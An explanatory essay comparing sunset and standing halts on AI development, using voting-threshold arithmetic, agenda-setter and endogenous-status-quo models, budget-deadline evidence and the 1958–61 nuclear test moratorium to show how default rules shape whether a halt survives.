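# What happens to an AI halt when no vote succeeds: sunset clauses and standing halts compared

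## Two kinds of halt, and when the difference between them matters

A halt on AI development is an agreement, law or company undertaking to stop some of the work, usually the training of the most capable models, for a time or until something changes. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled an American bill that would pause the most powerful systems until a new federal department is fully staffed and has written safety rules. Two months later the AI company Anthropic put off the first stage of training its latest model from November to January, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with safety progress by then, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.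 Every halt needs some rule about how it ends, and where several parties share the decision, the rule must cover what happens if they cannot agree. There are two basic options: a sunset halt ends on a set date unless the parties vote to renew it, while a standing halt continues until they vote to lift it.

Suppose that fifteen states have halted the training of AI systems above a certain size and set up a council to run the halt, where each state has one vote and a decision needs ten. (No such council exists, and President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.) After two years, the council meets to decide the halt's future, and eight states want to continue it while seven want to end it. With the same states, opinions and voting rule, the outcome depends on the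 kind of halt. If it is a sunset halt, the council votes on whether to renew it. The motion fails with eight votes, and training may resume when the term runs out. If it is a standing halt, the vote is on whether to lift it, and the halt continues because that motion gets only seven votes.

### The terms, and the ways a vote can fail

The default outcome is what happens if no proposal gets enough votes. Writers on bargaining call it the reversion point or the status quo, though "status quo" can mislead here because on the last day of a sunset halt, the halt is still in force but the default outcome is that it ends. The threshold is the number or share of votes a decision needs to pass. A blocking minority is the smallest group that can stop a decision by refusing to support it. On this council it is six members, since only nine votes remain without them, too few to pass a decision. A member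 who abstains votes neither yes nor no.

Review clauses and withdrawal clauses can be mistaken for rules that end a halt. A review clause requires the parties to re-examine a measure by a certain date, but if they disagree, the default rule decides whether the measure continues. A withdrawal clause lets a single party leave after giving notice. Withdrawals can leave a standing halt in force but binding on few states. If lifting the halt takes ten votes and only nine states are in favor, those nine can still withdraw one by one.

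The council's motion failed because it got too few yes votes. A veto lets far fewer people block a motion. Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The Topology of Simple Games*, define a vetoer as a player without whom no group can win, and give the permanent members of the UN Security Council as their example. If one of the fifteen states had that power, it could block the renewal of a sunset halt or the lifting of a standing one, even if the other fourteen voted in favor.

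A vote can also fail for lack of a quorum, the number of members who must take part, whichever way they vote, for the result to have legal effect. With a quorum of twelve, four states could stop any decision by staying away, two fewer than they would need to block it by voting no. Or an item may never come to a vote. An early edition of the UN General Assembly's rules let a majority of the members present and voting add items to the agenda or delete them, so a question could fail without a vote on its substance. Each of these failures leads to the default outcome, so a state that prefers the default has several ways to get it, and a state that wants a different outcome must prevent all of them.

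### The deadlock range

How often the default decides depends on the threshold. Let *s* be the share of members who support the halt and *q* the threshold as a share of all members, and suppose for now that everybody votes. A sunset halt continues if its supporters can renew it:

*s* ≥ *q*

A standing halt ends only if its opponents, whose share is 1 − *s*, reach the threshold. It therefore continues if 1 − *s* < *q*, which is the same as:

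*s* > 1 − *q*

Both kinds of halt continue when support is at *q* or above, and both end when it is at 1 − *q* or below. Between those levels, the members can neither renew the halt nor lift it, so the default outcome applies. This deadlock range has a width of *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1.

| Threshold | Width of the deadlock range | Votes needed on a council of 15 | Supporters of the halt at which the default decides |
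|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0 | 8 | none |
| Two thirds | 1/3 | 10 | 6 to 9 |
| Three quarters | 1/2 | 12 | 4 to 11 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 15 | 1 to 14 |

May's theorem explains the zero at simple majority. As Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* explains, the theorem shows that only majority rule meets four conditions. One is neutrality, which means that if all the voters reverse their preferences, the decision reverses too. A higher threshold is not neutral, because it favours whichever outcome is the default. At simple majority, the default decides little beyond ties, which are possible when the number of votes is even. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, for example, the President's ruling on a point of order stands unless a majority of the members present and voting overrules it, so an evenly split Assembly leaves the ruling in place.

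The width of the range measures how many levels of support it covers, not how likely each level is. If thirteen states on a council reliably back the halt, the choice of default makes no difference under a two-thirds rule. Deadlock is still a concern because, if adopting the halt also took ten votes, support started at ten or more and any decline would pass through the deadlock range before support was low enough to lift a standing halt. If the halt passed with exactly ten votes, one change of mind is enough to end it at the next renewal under a sunset rule, whereas ending it under a standing rule takes five.

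### Two thirds of what?

In real councils some members do not vote, so the treaty must specify whether "two thirds" means two thirds of the members or two thirds of the votes cast. Suppose seven states favour the halt, three oppose it and five abstain. A motion to renew a sunset halt gets seven votes. It fails if the treaty counts members, because it needs ten votes, but passes if the treaty counts votes cast, because it then needs exactly seven. A motion to lift a standing halt gets three votes and fails under either rule. So if the treaty counts members, a sunset halt ends and a standing halt continues, while if it counts votes cast, both continue.

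In *Absolute Voting Rules*, the legal scholar Vermeule (2005) argues that a voting threshold is incomplete until it specifies what it is a fraction of, and that this choice matters at least as much as the fraction. In his example, 40 members of a body of 100 vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 do not vote. The measure passes if the rule requires two thirds of the votes cast, but fails if it requires a bare majority of all members. He also cites the US Senate's vote on the Twelfth Amendment, which changed how electors choose a president. Of the 34 senators, 22 voted in favour, 10 voted against and 2 were not recorded. Two thirds of all members would have been 23 votes, while two thirds of the 32 recorded votes was 22. The amendment is in the Constitution, so the smaller base prevailed.

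One institution can use both methods. A legal opinion on the UN General Assembly's rules distinguishes decisions on important questions, which need two thirds of the members present and voting, from a decision made outside a session to meet away from Headquarters, which needs an absolute majority of the membership. The UN had 150 members at the time, so moving the session took 76 states, while 60 could have carried an important question if only 90 had voted.

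When the threshold is a share of all members, every abstention works as a vote for the default outcome. With five abstentions on the fifteen-state council, the ten remaining states would have to be unanimous to decide anything. Abstention on this scale does occur. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, sorted the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) by how they vote, and classed 38 states as frequent abstainers and 27 as tending to vote with Russia. It argued that the abstainers make two thirds harder to reach in the OPCW's Executive Council. The categories are FDD's own, and its memo urges Washington to press the abstainers, but its arithmetic is right wherever abstentions stay in the count. They are left out of the count in the OPCW's full Conference, where the Chemical Weapons Convention requires two thirds of the members present and voting once 24 hours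 of seeking consensus have failed.

Vermeule recommends counting all members, including those absent, in many settings because it protects an absent majority from a minority that turns up in force. He adds that this protects only against changes to the status quo. Counting all members therefore protects a standing halt from a surprise vote to lift it, but makes a sunset halt harder to renew, because each absent supporter has the same effect as a vote against renewal.

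### The same rule in two wordings

When all fifteen states vote on a single yes-or-no question, changing a halt's default can have the same effect as changing its voting threshold. A standing halt that needs ten votes to lift stays in force whenever six or more states support it, because at most nine are left to vote against it. A sunset halt that needs six votes to renew also stays in force whenever six or more states support it. Changing a ten-vote sunset halt into a ten-vote standing halt therefore has the same effect as cutting the votes needed for renewal from ten to six, so negotiators who defend a high renewal threshold give up four of those votes if they concede the default.

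This result has a general form in the mathematics of voting, where a simple game is a list of which groups of voters are large enough to win. Valentiner and Volić define the dual of a game as another game in which a group wins exactly when everyone outside it would lose in the original. If the original game is a vote to lift the halt that needs ten votes out of fifteen, a group of six wins in the dual because the other nine voters cannot lift the halt. The dual therefore lists the groups that can keep the halt in place. A game is its own dual when every split of the voters leaves exactly one side winning. This is true of a fifteen-member council that decides by eight votes, so its deadlock range is empty. It is not true of four voters with a threshold of three, because a two-two split leaves both sides losing.

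A treaty that lets six states out of fifteen renew a halt is equivalent to one under which the halt remains until ten states vote to end it, provided that nine states cannot undo the renewal by some other motion. Few people would guess this from the wording, because the first would look like minority rule and the second sounds like ordinary caution. Vermeule (2005), in *Submajority Rules*, collects provisions that let a minority change the status quo, and reports that scholars tend to assume such rules do not exist, have no merit, or are unstable because the next majority will undo the result.

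Under the chemical weapons treaty, one member can demand a challenge inspection on another's territory. Stopping the inspection takes a three-quarters majority of the council, according to OPCW's *Executive Council* page, whereas other matters of substance generally take two thirds to approve. In effect, anything over a quarter of the council is enough to let inspectors in. States accepted this rule, though they might have rejected a clause that explicitly gave a quarter of the council that power.

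### What breaks the equivalence

The first difference arises when some states don't vote. Suppose that four states support the halt, five oppose it and six don't vote. A standing halt continues, because the motion to lift it gets only five of the ten votes it needs. A sunset halt ends, because the motion to renew it gets only four of the six it needs. The outcomes are sure to match only if every state that stays silent under one rule would have voted under the other, and some might not. Vermeule points out that a member who can defeat a measure by not voting never has to oppose it openly, and can claim to be busy or undecided. A government that fears offending a powerful neighbour, or its own AI companies, may stay silent for this reason. Its silence helps to keep a standing halt but to end a sunset halt. Jeremy Bentham thought this kind of absence a betrayal of duty. Vermeule is more tolerant,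 because he thinks the pressure sometimes comes from narrow interests to which nobody should have to answer.

Control of the agenda matters for a similar reason. Supporters of a sunset halt need a meeting, a quorum and a motion before the term runs out, so a chair who opposes the halt can end it simply by delaying. Under a standing halt, delay helps the halt's supporters. A treaty can limit the effect of delay by letting a minority force a vote. Vermeule notes that many international organisations let a set fraction of their members convene an emergency session or insist on a recorded vote.

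The equivalence also covers only one vote, and a halt may face many. Losing once ends the halt under either wording, so its survival depends heavily on how many votes it faces. If a halt has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each vote, and the votes are independent, its chance of surviving ten is about 35 per cent. A sunset halt with a one-year term faces those ten votes in ten years, on dates everyone knows. A standing halt might face two in the same period, or thirty. Its opponents can choose when to force a vote, perhaps in a week when several supporters are absent or a month when a rival outside the treaty has pulled ahead, and they can try again after a defeat.

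A known end date gives everyone something to prepare for. Companies under a sunset halt can buy chips, keep a team together and have a training run ready for the first lawful day. Under a standing halt, the same spending pays off only if a vote to lift the halt succeeds, which may never happen. Amodei called even Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, being ready on the first day is a considerable advantage. Supporters of the halt can also use the date to finish safety work or line up votes. Support, which the formula treats as fixed, can therefore change as the date approaches, and bargaining models suggest that the proposals under consideration change with it.

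## How the default changes what people vote for

When a council votes on whether to renew or lift a halt, somebody has written the motion, and the default affects what that person can get passed. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled this for local budgets in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. A public body such as a school board, which they call the agenda setter, has the sole right to put a budget to a referendum. It wants the largest budget it can get, and voters can only accept or reject its proposal. If they reject it, the law fixes what the district spends instead.

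The same reasoning applies to a compute cap, a limit on the computing power a single training run may use. In this example, the fifteen-state council sets the cap by simple majority. When the states are ranked from strictest to loosest, the eighth is in the middle. It wants a cap of 10 units and dislikes a cap of 13 as much as a cap of 7. The default is 0, which amounts to a full halt, and a state that wants the highest possible cap writes the only proposal.

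The proposer does not need to offer 10, the middle state's ideal. If the motion fails, the cap is 0, which is 10 units from that ideal, so the middle state prefers a cap of 19, which is only 9 units away. The seven states that want a looser cap also prefer 19 to 0, so the motion passes with at least eight votes. The proposer can raise the cap to just under 20. At 20, the middle state would be equally far from its ideal whether the motion passed or failed.

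| Default cap | Caps the middle state prefers to the default | Result when the proposer wants the highest cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0 and below 20 | just under 20 |
| 4 | above 4 and below 16 | just under 16 |
| 8 | above 8 and below 12 | just under 12 |
| 10 | none | 10 |
| 15 | above 5 and below 15 | 15 |

If the middle state's ideal cap is *m* and the default *d* is below it, the proposer can get a cap of almost 2*m* − *d*. Making the default one unit stricter therefore makes the final rule one unit looser. When the default is at or above *m*, any higher cap would lose, so the proposer leaves the default alone.

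A standing halt makes the default 0, and an expired sunset halt makes it no cap. With this proposer, the first leads to a cap of almost 20 and the second to no cap. The middle state would do better with a default of 8 or 10 than with either. If the proposer instead wants the lowest possible cap, the danger comes from a high default. When the default is 14, the middle state will accept anything above 6, and when it is 20 or more, the state will accept even a cap barely above 0. A higher voting threshold weakens the proposer, who must then satisfy a less willing state. If the motion needs ten votes, the sixth-strictest state casts the deciding vote, and if that state wants a cap of 8, a default of 0 leads to a cap of at most 16.

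Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can spend on the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve an expensive replacement even though every voter would prefer a cheaper one, because the expensive one is the only replacement on offer.

Romer and Rosenthal also applied the model to sunset laws. A 1976 bill in Congress would have required federal programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years, after a review that started from zero. Its critics mostly worried about the number of reviews. Romer and Rosenthal thought it might also strengthen the agencies it was meant to discipline, because a legislature that cannot accept a zero budget for defence or the courts will accept a large one. A sunset halt could have the same effect. If most states dread its expiry,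 the state that drafts the renewal can add an exemption for its own companies, and the others may accept it to keep the halt in place.

How much voters dread a halt lapsing depends on what rules would then apply. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that whether a temporary American law gets renewed depends on the permanent policy that would apply without it and on whether key legislators find that policy acceptable. Two sunset halts with identical wording could therefore fare differently if one gives way to national licensing rules and the other to no rules at all.

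These results hold only if the proposer controls the agenda. If any state can move an amendment, somebody will propose 10, which beats every other cap in a majority vote. The model also assumes a single vote, full turnout and a proposer who knows what everyone wants. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) also considers uncertain turnout and a series of elections. Treaty councils often let members propose amendments, so the basic model fits them poorly. It fits better in the last hours before a deadline, when one text is under consideration and there is no time to negotiate another.

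### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon offered a good test because each school district's default, the amount it could levy without a vote, came largely from its distant past. Anything above that limit needed voters' approval every year. Simplifying slightly, Romer and Rosenthal describe the limit as a base figure tied to the district's spending in 1916, plus 6 per cent a year, compounded annually. By 1978, a base of $10,000 would have grown to about $371,000. Bases varied widely, and in many districts the default was zero.

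The default should not affect spending if school boards have to compete with rival proposals, but a district whose board controls the agenda should spend more when the default is low. So if boards control the agenda, districts with a high base from 1916 should, oddly, have smaller school budgets sixty years later than otherwise similar districts with a low base.

*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* examined the Oregon school districts that held referendums between 1981 and 1986. It found that large districts used inadequate tax bases and the implied threat of closing schools to get more spending than voters wanted. Voters still had influence, since spending also varied with the characteristics of the median voter.

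In 1987 Oregon changed the default so that, until 1990, a district that lost its referendum could still spend at least as much as in the previous year, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, used this "safety net" to test the model again. They found that it made boards much less able to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the default. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between districts, because the same districts faced two different defaults under otherwise similar voting arrangements. Other things may also have changed in those years, but the result fits the model's prediction that a higher default weakens the board.

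District size seems to matter. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied referendums in 544 New York school districts in the 1975–76 school year. Large districts behaved more like the model's budget-maximising board, while proposals in small ones came closer to what the median voter wanted. A council of fifteen governments may resemble the small districts, since its members have staff who read the drafts and can organise against them. The Oregon evidence therefore applies best to a council where a chair or a powerful member controls the text, though the size of the effect there is unknown.

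### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

Before 1987, Oregon's voters could approve a levy without changing what would happen the next year if no vote succeeded. By contrast, lifting a standing halt changes the default, because AI training then remains lawful until states agree to stop it again. A state that wants the halt lifted for now might therefore vote to keep it, in case states can't agree to restore it later.

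In a two-period example, a halt is in force and two blocs, A and B, must both agree to any change. Lifting the halt is worth +1 per period to each bloc, compared with keeping it. But there is a one-half probability that the second period turns bad, in which case having no halt is worth −4 to A and still +1 to B.

If they lift the halt with no end date, A gains 1 in the first period. In the second it gains another 1 if things go well. If they go badly, A wants the halt back, B refuses, and A loses 4. A therefore expects:

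1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × (−4) = −0.5

If A refuses to lift the halt now, it gets nothing in the first period. In the second, the blocs lift the halt if things go well and A blocks lifting it if they go badly, so A expects ½ × 1, or +0.5. A therefore refuses, although both blocs would gain from lifting the halt today.

If the permission to train expires after one period, the halt returns unless both blocs agree otherwise. A gains 1 immediately and keeps its veto for the second period, so it expects +1.5 and agrees.

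| Decision in the first period | A expects | B expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the halt | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Lift it with no end date | −0.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| Lift it for one period | +1.5 | +1.5 | +3 |

B would rather have permanent permission, but A will never grant it, so B has to choose between 0.5 and 1.5. With other numbers, A refuses to lift the halt permanently whenever the probability of the bad case multiplied by the loss it would cause exceeds 1. If the loss is 4, A refuses at any probability above one in four.

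A sunset halt can also win agreement when no halt is in force. Suppose an accident has persuaded both blocs that each would gain 1 from a halt now. With probability one half, a rival outside the treaty then pulls ahead, after which B would lose 4 from the halt and A would still gain 1. The arithmetic is the same as before with the blocs swapped, so B rejects a standing halt but accepts one that expires after a period.

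A withdrawal clause breaks this symmetry. If B can leave, it has less to fear from a standing halt. But A cannot protect itself from a permanent permission by leaving, because B's training, which is what hurts A, would continue. Easy withdrawal should therefore reduce the fear of being stuck with a halt, but not the fear of being unable to restore one that has lapsed.

The example leaves out two things that matter between states. The first is that A might be able to compensate B for restoring the halt. If A could do this in the bad case for less than 2, it would agree to lift the halt today even without an expiry date. States do make such trades, through aid or market access, though B might demand more once A was desperate. The second is that models trained under a temporary permission still exist after it expires and the rule returns. If that one period of training does A lasting harm worth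 more than 1, A is better off refusing even a temporary permission.

### What happens over many votes

*Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) analyses a negotiation of this kind that never ends. In each period two players choose between two policies, and their choice stays in force until both agree to change it. Economists call this an endogenous status quo. Events shift the players' preferences, but one player always leans further towards a particular policy than the other player does.

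Call the policies "halt" and "no halt", and let *θ* be what a player gets this period from no halt and −*θ* what it gets from a halt. If only today mattered, the player would vote for no halt whenever *θ* was positive. Since today's choice is also tomorrow's default, it votes for no halt only when *θ* exceeds a cutoff:

*c* = (*δ*/2) × [*V*(halt) − *V*(no halt)]

Here *δ* is the weight the player gives to the next period relative to this one, and each *V* is the payoff it expects from then on under the corresponding default. A player that wants the halt as the default has a positive cutoff, so it rejects some changes it would like today.

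The default can make players vote against each other much more often than their preferences conflict. In one numerical example, applied here to a halt, both players prefer no halt on average, one clearly and the other barely. Their preferences conflict in 34 per cent of periods, but they vote against each other in 77 per cent. The player with the weaker preference votes to keep the halt, even though on average it would rather not have one. It does so because the default matters only when the two disagree, and in those periods it is the player that wants the halt.

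These defensive votes reinforce each other. If each side expects the other to be stubborn, it expects the default to last longer and so has more reason to defend it. The published version of the article, Dziuda and Loeper (2016), reports that negotiations can stop completely even between players with almost the same preferences, if they care enough about the future.

Under simple majority, the same middle voter decides whether to impose a halt and whether to lift it, so it can vote for the change it currently favours and reverse it later. Under a higher threshold, different voters decide the two questions. This creates the deadlock range and gives states inside it a reason to vote against changes they currently favour, since they may be unable to reverse them. The number of governments that want a halt today can therefore be a poor predictor of how many will vote for one.

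A rule designed to protect a halt can prevent it from starting. Dziuda and Loeper model three players under a rule that requires two votes to impose a policy but all three to remove it. Here, that policy stands for the halt. In their example, the middle player leans against it on average. If a simple majority could start or end the halt, the players would go without one 69 per cent of the time. Under the biased rule, that share would fall to 55 per cent if everyone voted only on current preferences, but it rises to 99.96 per cent when the players look ahead. The middle player's vote is needed to start the halt, and that player knows that the keenest supporter could then block its removal. These figures depend on one set of assumptions.

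Dziuda and Loeper favour a default that past votes cannot change. Automatic sunset clauses are one way to get such a default, and Dziuda and Loeper count 24 American states whose laws end certain agencies or boards unless the legislature acts. They prove that a suitable fixed default gives the players at least as much combined welfare as an evolving one, provided the fixed default can differ with circumstances. If a single fixed default must cover all circumstances, the evolving one sometimes does slightly better. Higher combined welfare does not mean that each party gains, and states that would prefer different permanent defaults may fight over whether to have a sunset clause at all.

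The halt is the better fixed default in the two-period example because, when the blocs disagree, A loses 4 without a halt and B gains only 1. If the halt did the greater damage in the bad case, the same reasoning would favour letting it expire. The argument for sunset clauses in these models supports temporary departures from a well-chosen default. Whether the departure should be a halt or a permission depends on which mistake does more harm.

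### When a lasting default helps

A persistent default can also protect parties from each other. In *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) compare two rules for how two parties divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to their own side. Discretionary spending on the public good falls to zero unless the parties renew it, while mandatory spending continues until they change it. Both parties expect to do better under the mandatory rule when they are patient, power changes hands often and their views are not too far apart.

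This is because each party worries about what the other will propose when its turn comes. If spending falls to zero by default each year, the party in power is in as strong a position as Romer and Rosenthal's school board. If spending continues by default, the other party can reject a proposal and keep the existing spending. A standing halt could offer similar protection on a council where the chair rotates among governments with different views, so long as those views stay fairly stable.

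If they do not, persistence brings back the problem of bloc A. Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, look for rules that avoid both dangers. Suppose both parties in their two-period model know they will want less of the public good later. The first proposer sets permanent spending at the level that suits the second period and adds a one-off sum for the first. The second proposer then has no reason to reopen the deal. The equivalent for AI would be a modest restriction with no end date, plus a stricter one that expires. Bowen and colleagues credit a 2011 paper by their co-author Zápal with the related result that letting parties choose today's policy separately from tomorrow's default removes the pressure to accept a bad policy today for the sake of a better bargaining position.

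Over more than two periods, one permanent amount and one temporary amount are no longer enough, so the parties need sunset clauses with carefully chosen dates. If they cannot predict how conditions will change, any date they choose may be wrong. In that case, Bowen and colleagues recommend a permanent rule that adjusts to events. American unemployment insurance has had such a rule since 1971, which adds weeks of benefits when unemployment indicators pass set levels. A similar rule for AI would need an indicator that rival governments trusted. The danger of a new model is much harder to agree on than unemployment figures, and each government would have strong reasons to dispute any reading that went against it.

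If expiry makes agreement easier, proposals with sunset clauses should pass more often, but this is hard to check. *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) tests the idea on bills in the American Congress and points out that legislators may add a sunset clause because a bill is already in trouble. A simple comparison of pass rates would then make the clauses look less useful than they are. Treaties raise the same difficulty, because governments probably choose a fixed term most often when they trust each other least. If fixed-term treaties collapse more often than permanent ones, the term may not be the cause.

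### Budget deadlines and painful defaults

In American state budget negotiations, the default hurts the people who have to agree. *Late budgets* (Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen, 2012) collected completion dates for state budgets from 1988 to 2007 and found that 23 per cent were late. The main causes were divided government, where different parties hold the governorship and the legislature, and changes in the economy. The effect of economic changes fits the models above, since an old budget suits fewer people once conditions have changed.

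When a state misses its budget deadline, services continue with small cuts in some states, while in others the government shuts down. Klarner, Phillips and Muckler (2012) argue that late budgets harm lawmakers politically and personally, and that greater harm pushes them to compromise. Their data on state budgets support this. In the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns*, the political scientist Kirkland describes later work with Phillips that compares the effect of divided government under different rules. Divided government usually makes a late budget more likely, but it seems to make little difference where missing the deadline does lawmakers serious harm.

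The states were not assigned their rules at random, and those that allow a shutdown may differ from the rest in other ways. The finding is still plausible, because people compromise sooner when delay hurts them, but it is weaker evidence of whether the compromise is good. Oregon's voters also faced a painful default, which led those in large districts to approve more spending than they wanted.

Louk and Gamage (2015) propose default budgets that keep the government running when legislators fail to agree, drawing on American states where the old appropriations continue automatically. This protects the public from a shutdown, but if Klarner and colleagues are right, it also gives legislators less reason to settle. Good Authority's *Government shutdowns are the worst kind of budgetary reversion* notes that parliamentary systems avoid shutdowns but have less stable governments as a result. A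 council of states couldn't follow the parliamentary model, because it cannot dissolve itself and ask voters for a new membership.

Budget deadlines work because nearly everyone with a vote loses something when one is missed. But states that want to resume training may welcome the end of a sunset halt, and they are the only states that a standing halt puts under pressure. To create similar pressure to compromise, a treaty would need a default that supporters and opponents of the halt both disliked more than a reasonable compromise. Even then, the people who decide would have to face consequences for failing to agree. A state legislator has to answer to voters for a government shutdown, whereas a diplomat who blocks a deal may be following instructions and be praised for it.

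## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 and the American testing halt since 1992

The American promise not to test nuclear weapons expired on 31 December 1959. Negotiators in Geneva had no treaty to replace it, so by default the United States was free to test again. Yet none of the three states that had stopped testing resumed for another twenty months. Whether the United States resumed depended largely on who would be blamed for going first.

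Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Public alarm about radioactive fallout was growing. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests, which put pressure on Washington to respond. President Eisenhower first agreed to a conference on whether cheating could be detected. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

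### A one-year offer

On 22 August 1958, the day after the Geneva meeting of experts ended, Eisenhower offered to stop American testing for one year from the start of negotiations (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). The offer depended on the other nuclear powers accepting the idea of a supervised ban, and it would lapse if the Soviet Union resumed testing. Under a treaty, the halt could continue year by year only if a review at the start of each year found that the inspection system was working and that wider arms control talks were making satisfactory progress.

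The 1958 moratorium was a sunset halt with demanding conditions for renewal. It could have ended because talks on wider disarmament had stalled, even if nobody had tested and the inspectors had no complaints. The physicist Hans Bethe, who advised the White House, thought the link to disarmament was unworkable, and the US government dropped it within a few months.

Officials also considered a halt of nine months. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records the objection that the United States would seem to be stopping only until it was ready for another test series in the middle of the next year. Other governments can see that a halt restricts the laboratories very little if it ends just when they next need to test.

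John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, opposed stopping tests. He worried that a temporary halt lasting as long as the test-ban talks might never end, because the talks were "likely to go on indefinitely". Eisenhower had told McCone's predecessor that the commission's position offered nothing except an endless arms race.

The Soviet Union wanted a standing halt instead. When the talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, its delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, proposed stopping tests at once and forever and discussing inspection later, TIME magazine reported. Each side's proposal suited its position on inspection, which the Americans wanted and the Soviets resisted. With a permanent ban already in place, Moscow could have refused inspectors and risked little, but under the American offer, a refusal would have brought American tests back within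 a year.

All three states hurried to test before the talks began. The last American shot was an underground explosion of about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union kept testing past the deadline, and its ambassador to the UN said it would continue until it had roughly matched the American and British tests of that year. On 7 November Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that these tests had released the United States from its offer. But he would continue the suspension "for the time being", and would reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop as well.

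Testing stopped, but the American commitment had lapsed under its own terms a week after it began. From then on, the moratorium consisted of three governments each choosing not to test.

### The end date arrives

Washington still treated 31 October 1959 as the end of its halt. Whether to continue depended heavily on inspection, and the case for inspection rested on seismology. In January 1959, White House science advisers announced that data from recent American tests had made it harder to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, which implied that a treaty would need more inspections. Soviet negotiators called the announcement a diversion. They were right to challenge the numbers, because, as Burr and Montford explain, Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. The work was so secret that the error took years to come to light,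 and in the meantime it made the American condition for a lasting halt look harder to meet.

In late August 1959, Eisenhower overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission and extended the halt by two months. The Geneva talks had just adjourned until 12 October, and he agreed with the State Department that the nineteen days between then and the old deadline were too few for any progress. Britain extended its own halt to match. A day later the Soviet Union announced that it would not test until another country did. TIME wrote that Washington could now either take the propaganda loss of testing first or leave the suspension in place without the inspections it wanted.

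The approaching date started an argument in the United States. Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York wanted underground tests to resume, presumably on 31 December, while Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted to extend the halt for another year. TIME reported that the administration planned to move quietly towards underground testing in 1960 unless the Soviets made real concessions. Officials had rejected marking the end of the moratorium with an explosion as "overly flamboyant".

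On 29 December, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the halt would expire two days later and that the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing". Weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. In place of the halt, he promised to announce any resumption of testing in advance, but he did not say how far in advance.

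| From | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1958 | No tests for one year, on conditions | Still testing |
| 7 November 1958 | No tests "for the time being" | Urged to stop, and does |
| Late August 1959 | No tests until 31 December | No tests until somebody else tests |
| 1 January 1960 | Free to test after an announcement | No tests until somebody else tests |
| 1 September 1961 | Underground tests from mid-September | Testing |

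### Twenty months without a commitment

Fear of blame was probably the main reason the United States did not use its freedom to test. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's first Secretary of State, had earlier asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". In January 1959 he refused even to propose a treaty that permitted underground tests, because the Soviets could then have broken off the talks and left Washington with all the blame. After the Soviet pledge, an American test would have both drawn blame and given Moscow a public reason to resume testing.

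The talks were also going better. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests, which a separate moratorium would cover. The heads of government were to settle how many inspections each country would accept and how long the moratorium would last at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement disappeared.

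Until the moratorium expired, its supporters had needed a renewal to keep the halt in place. After that, the halt would continue unless somebody in Washington proposed a test, persuaded the president and announced the decision to the world. The Pentagon pressed both Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, to resume testing, but a divided government kept the halt in place by postponing the decision.

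Inertia might not prolong an AI halt in the same way. A nuclear explosion is conspicuous and a head of government must approve it, whereas a company could resume training as soon as it was legal, without asking anyone. The moratorium also depended on all three governments continuing to refrain from testing. If any one of them tested, the others had little reason to hold back.

### How the moratorium ended

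France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first nuclear weapon in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and carried out three more tests by April 1961. None of the three original parties responded by testing, so the halt continued.

In late August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it set off its first explosion on 1 September. Khrushchev, like Kennedy, had been under pressure from his own military. On 5 September Kennedy ordered American tests to resume underground, and the first took place in mid-September. He held back from atmospheric tests until the spring of 1962.

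By late November, American officials were willing to say publicly that the Soviet series had included "almost fifty" explosions, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of government records. In recollections collected by ADST, an oral history archive, former American diplomats describe how the talks collapsed after the Soviet tests. The same archive lists the yield of one October explosion as 50 megatons, 2,500 times that of the last American shot of 1958. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons between the end of the halt and the end of 1962, a far faster pace than before the moratorium. The halt may have only delayed some of these tests, although the Berlin crisis and the arms race would also have raised the number.

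### What each side had prepared

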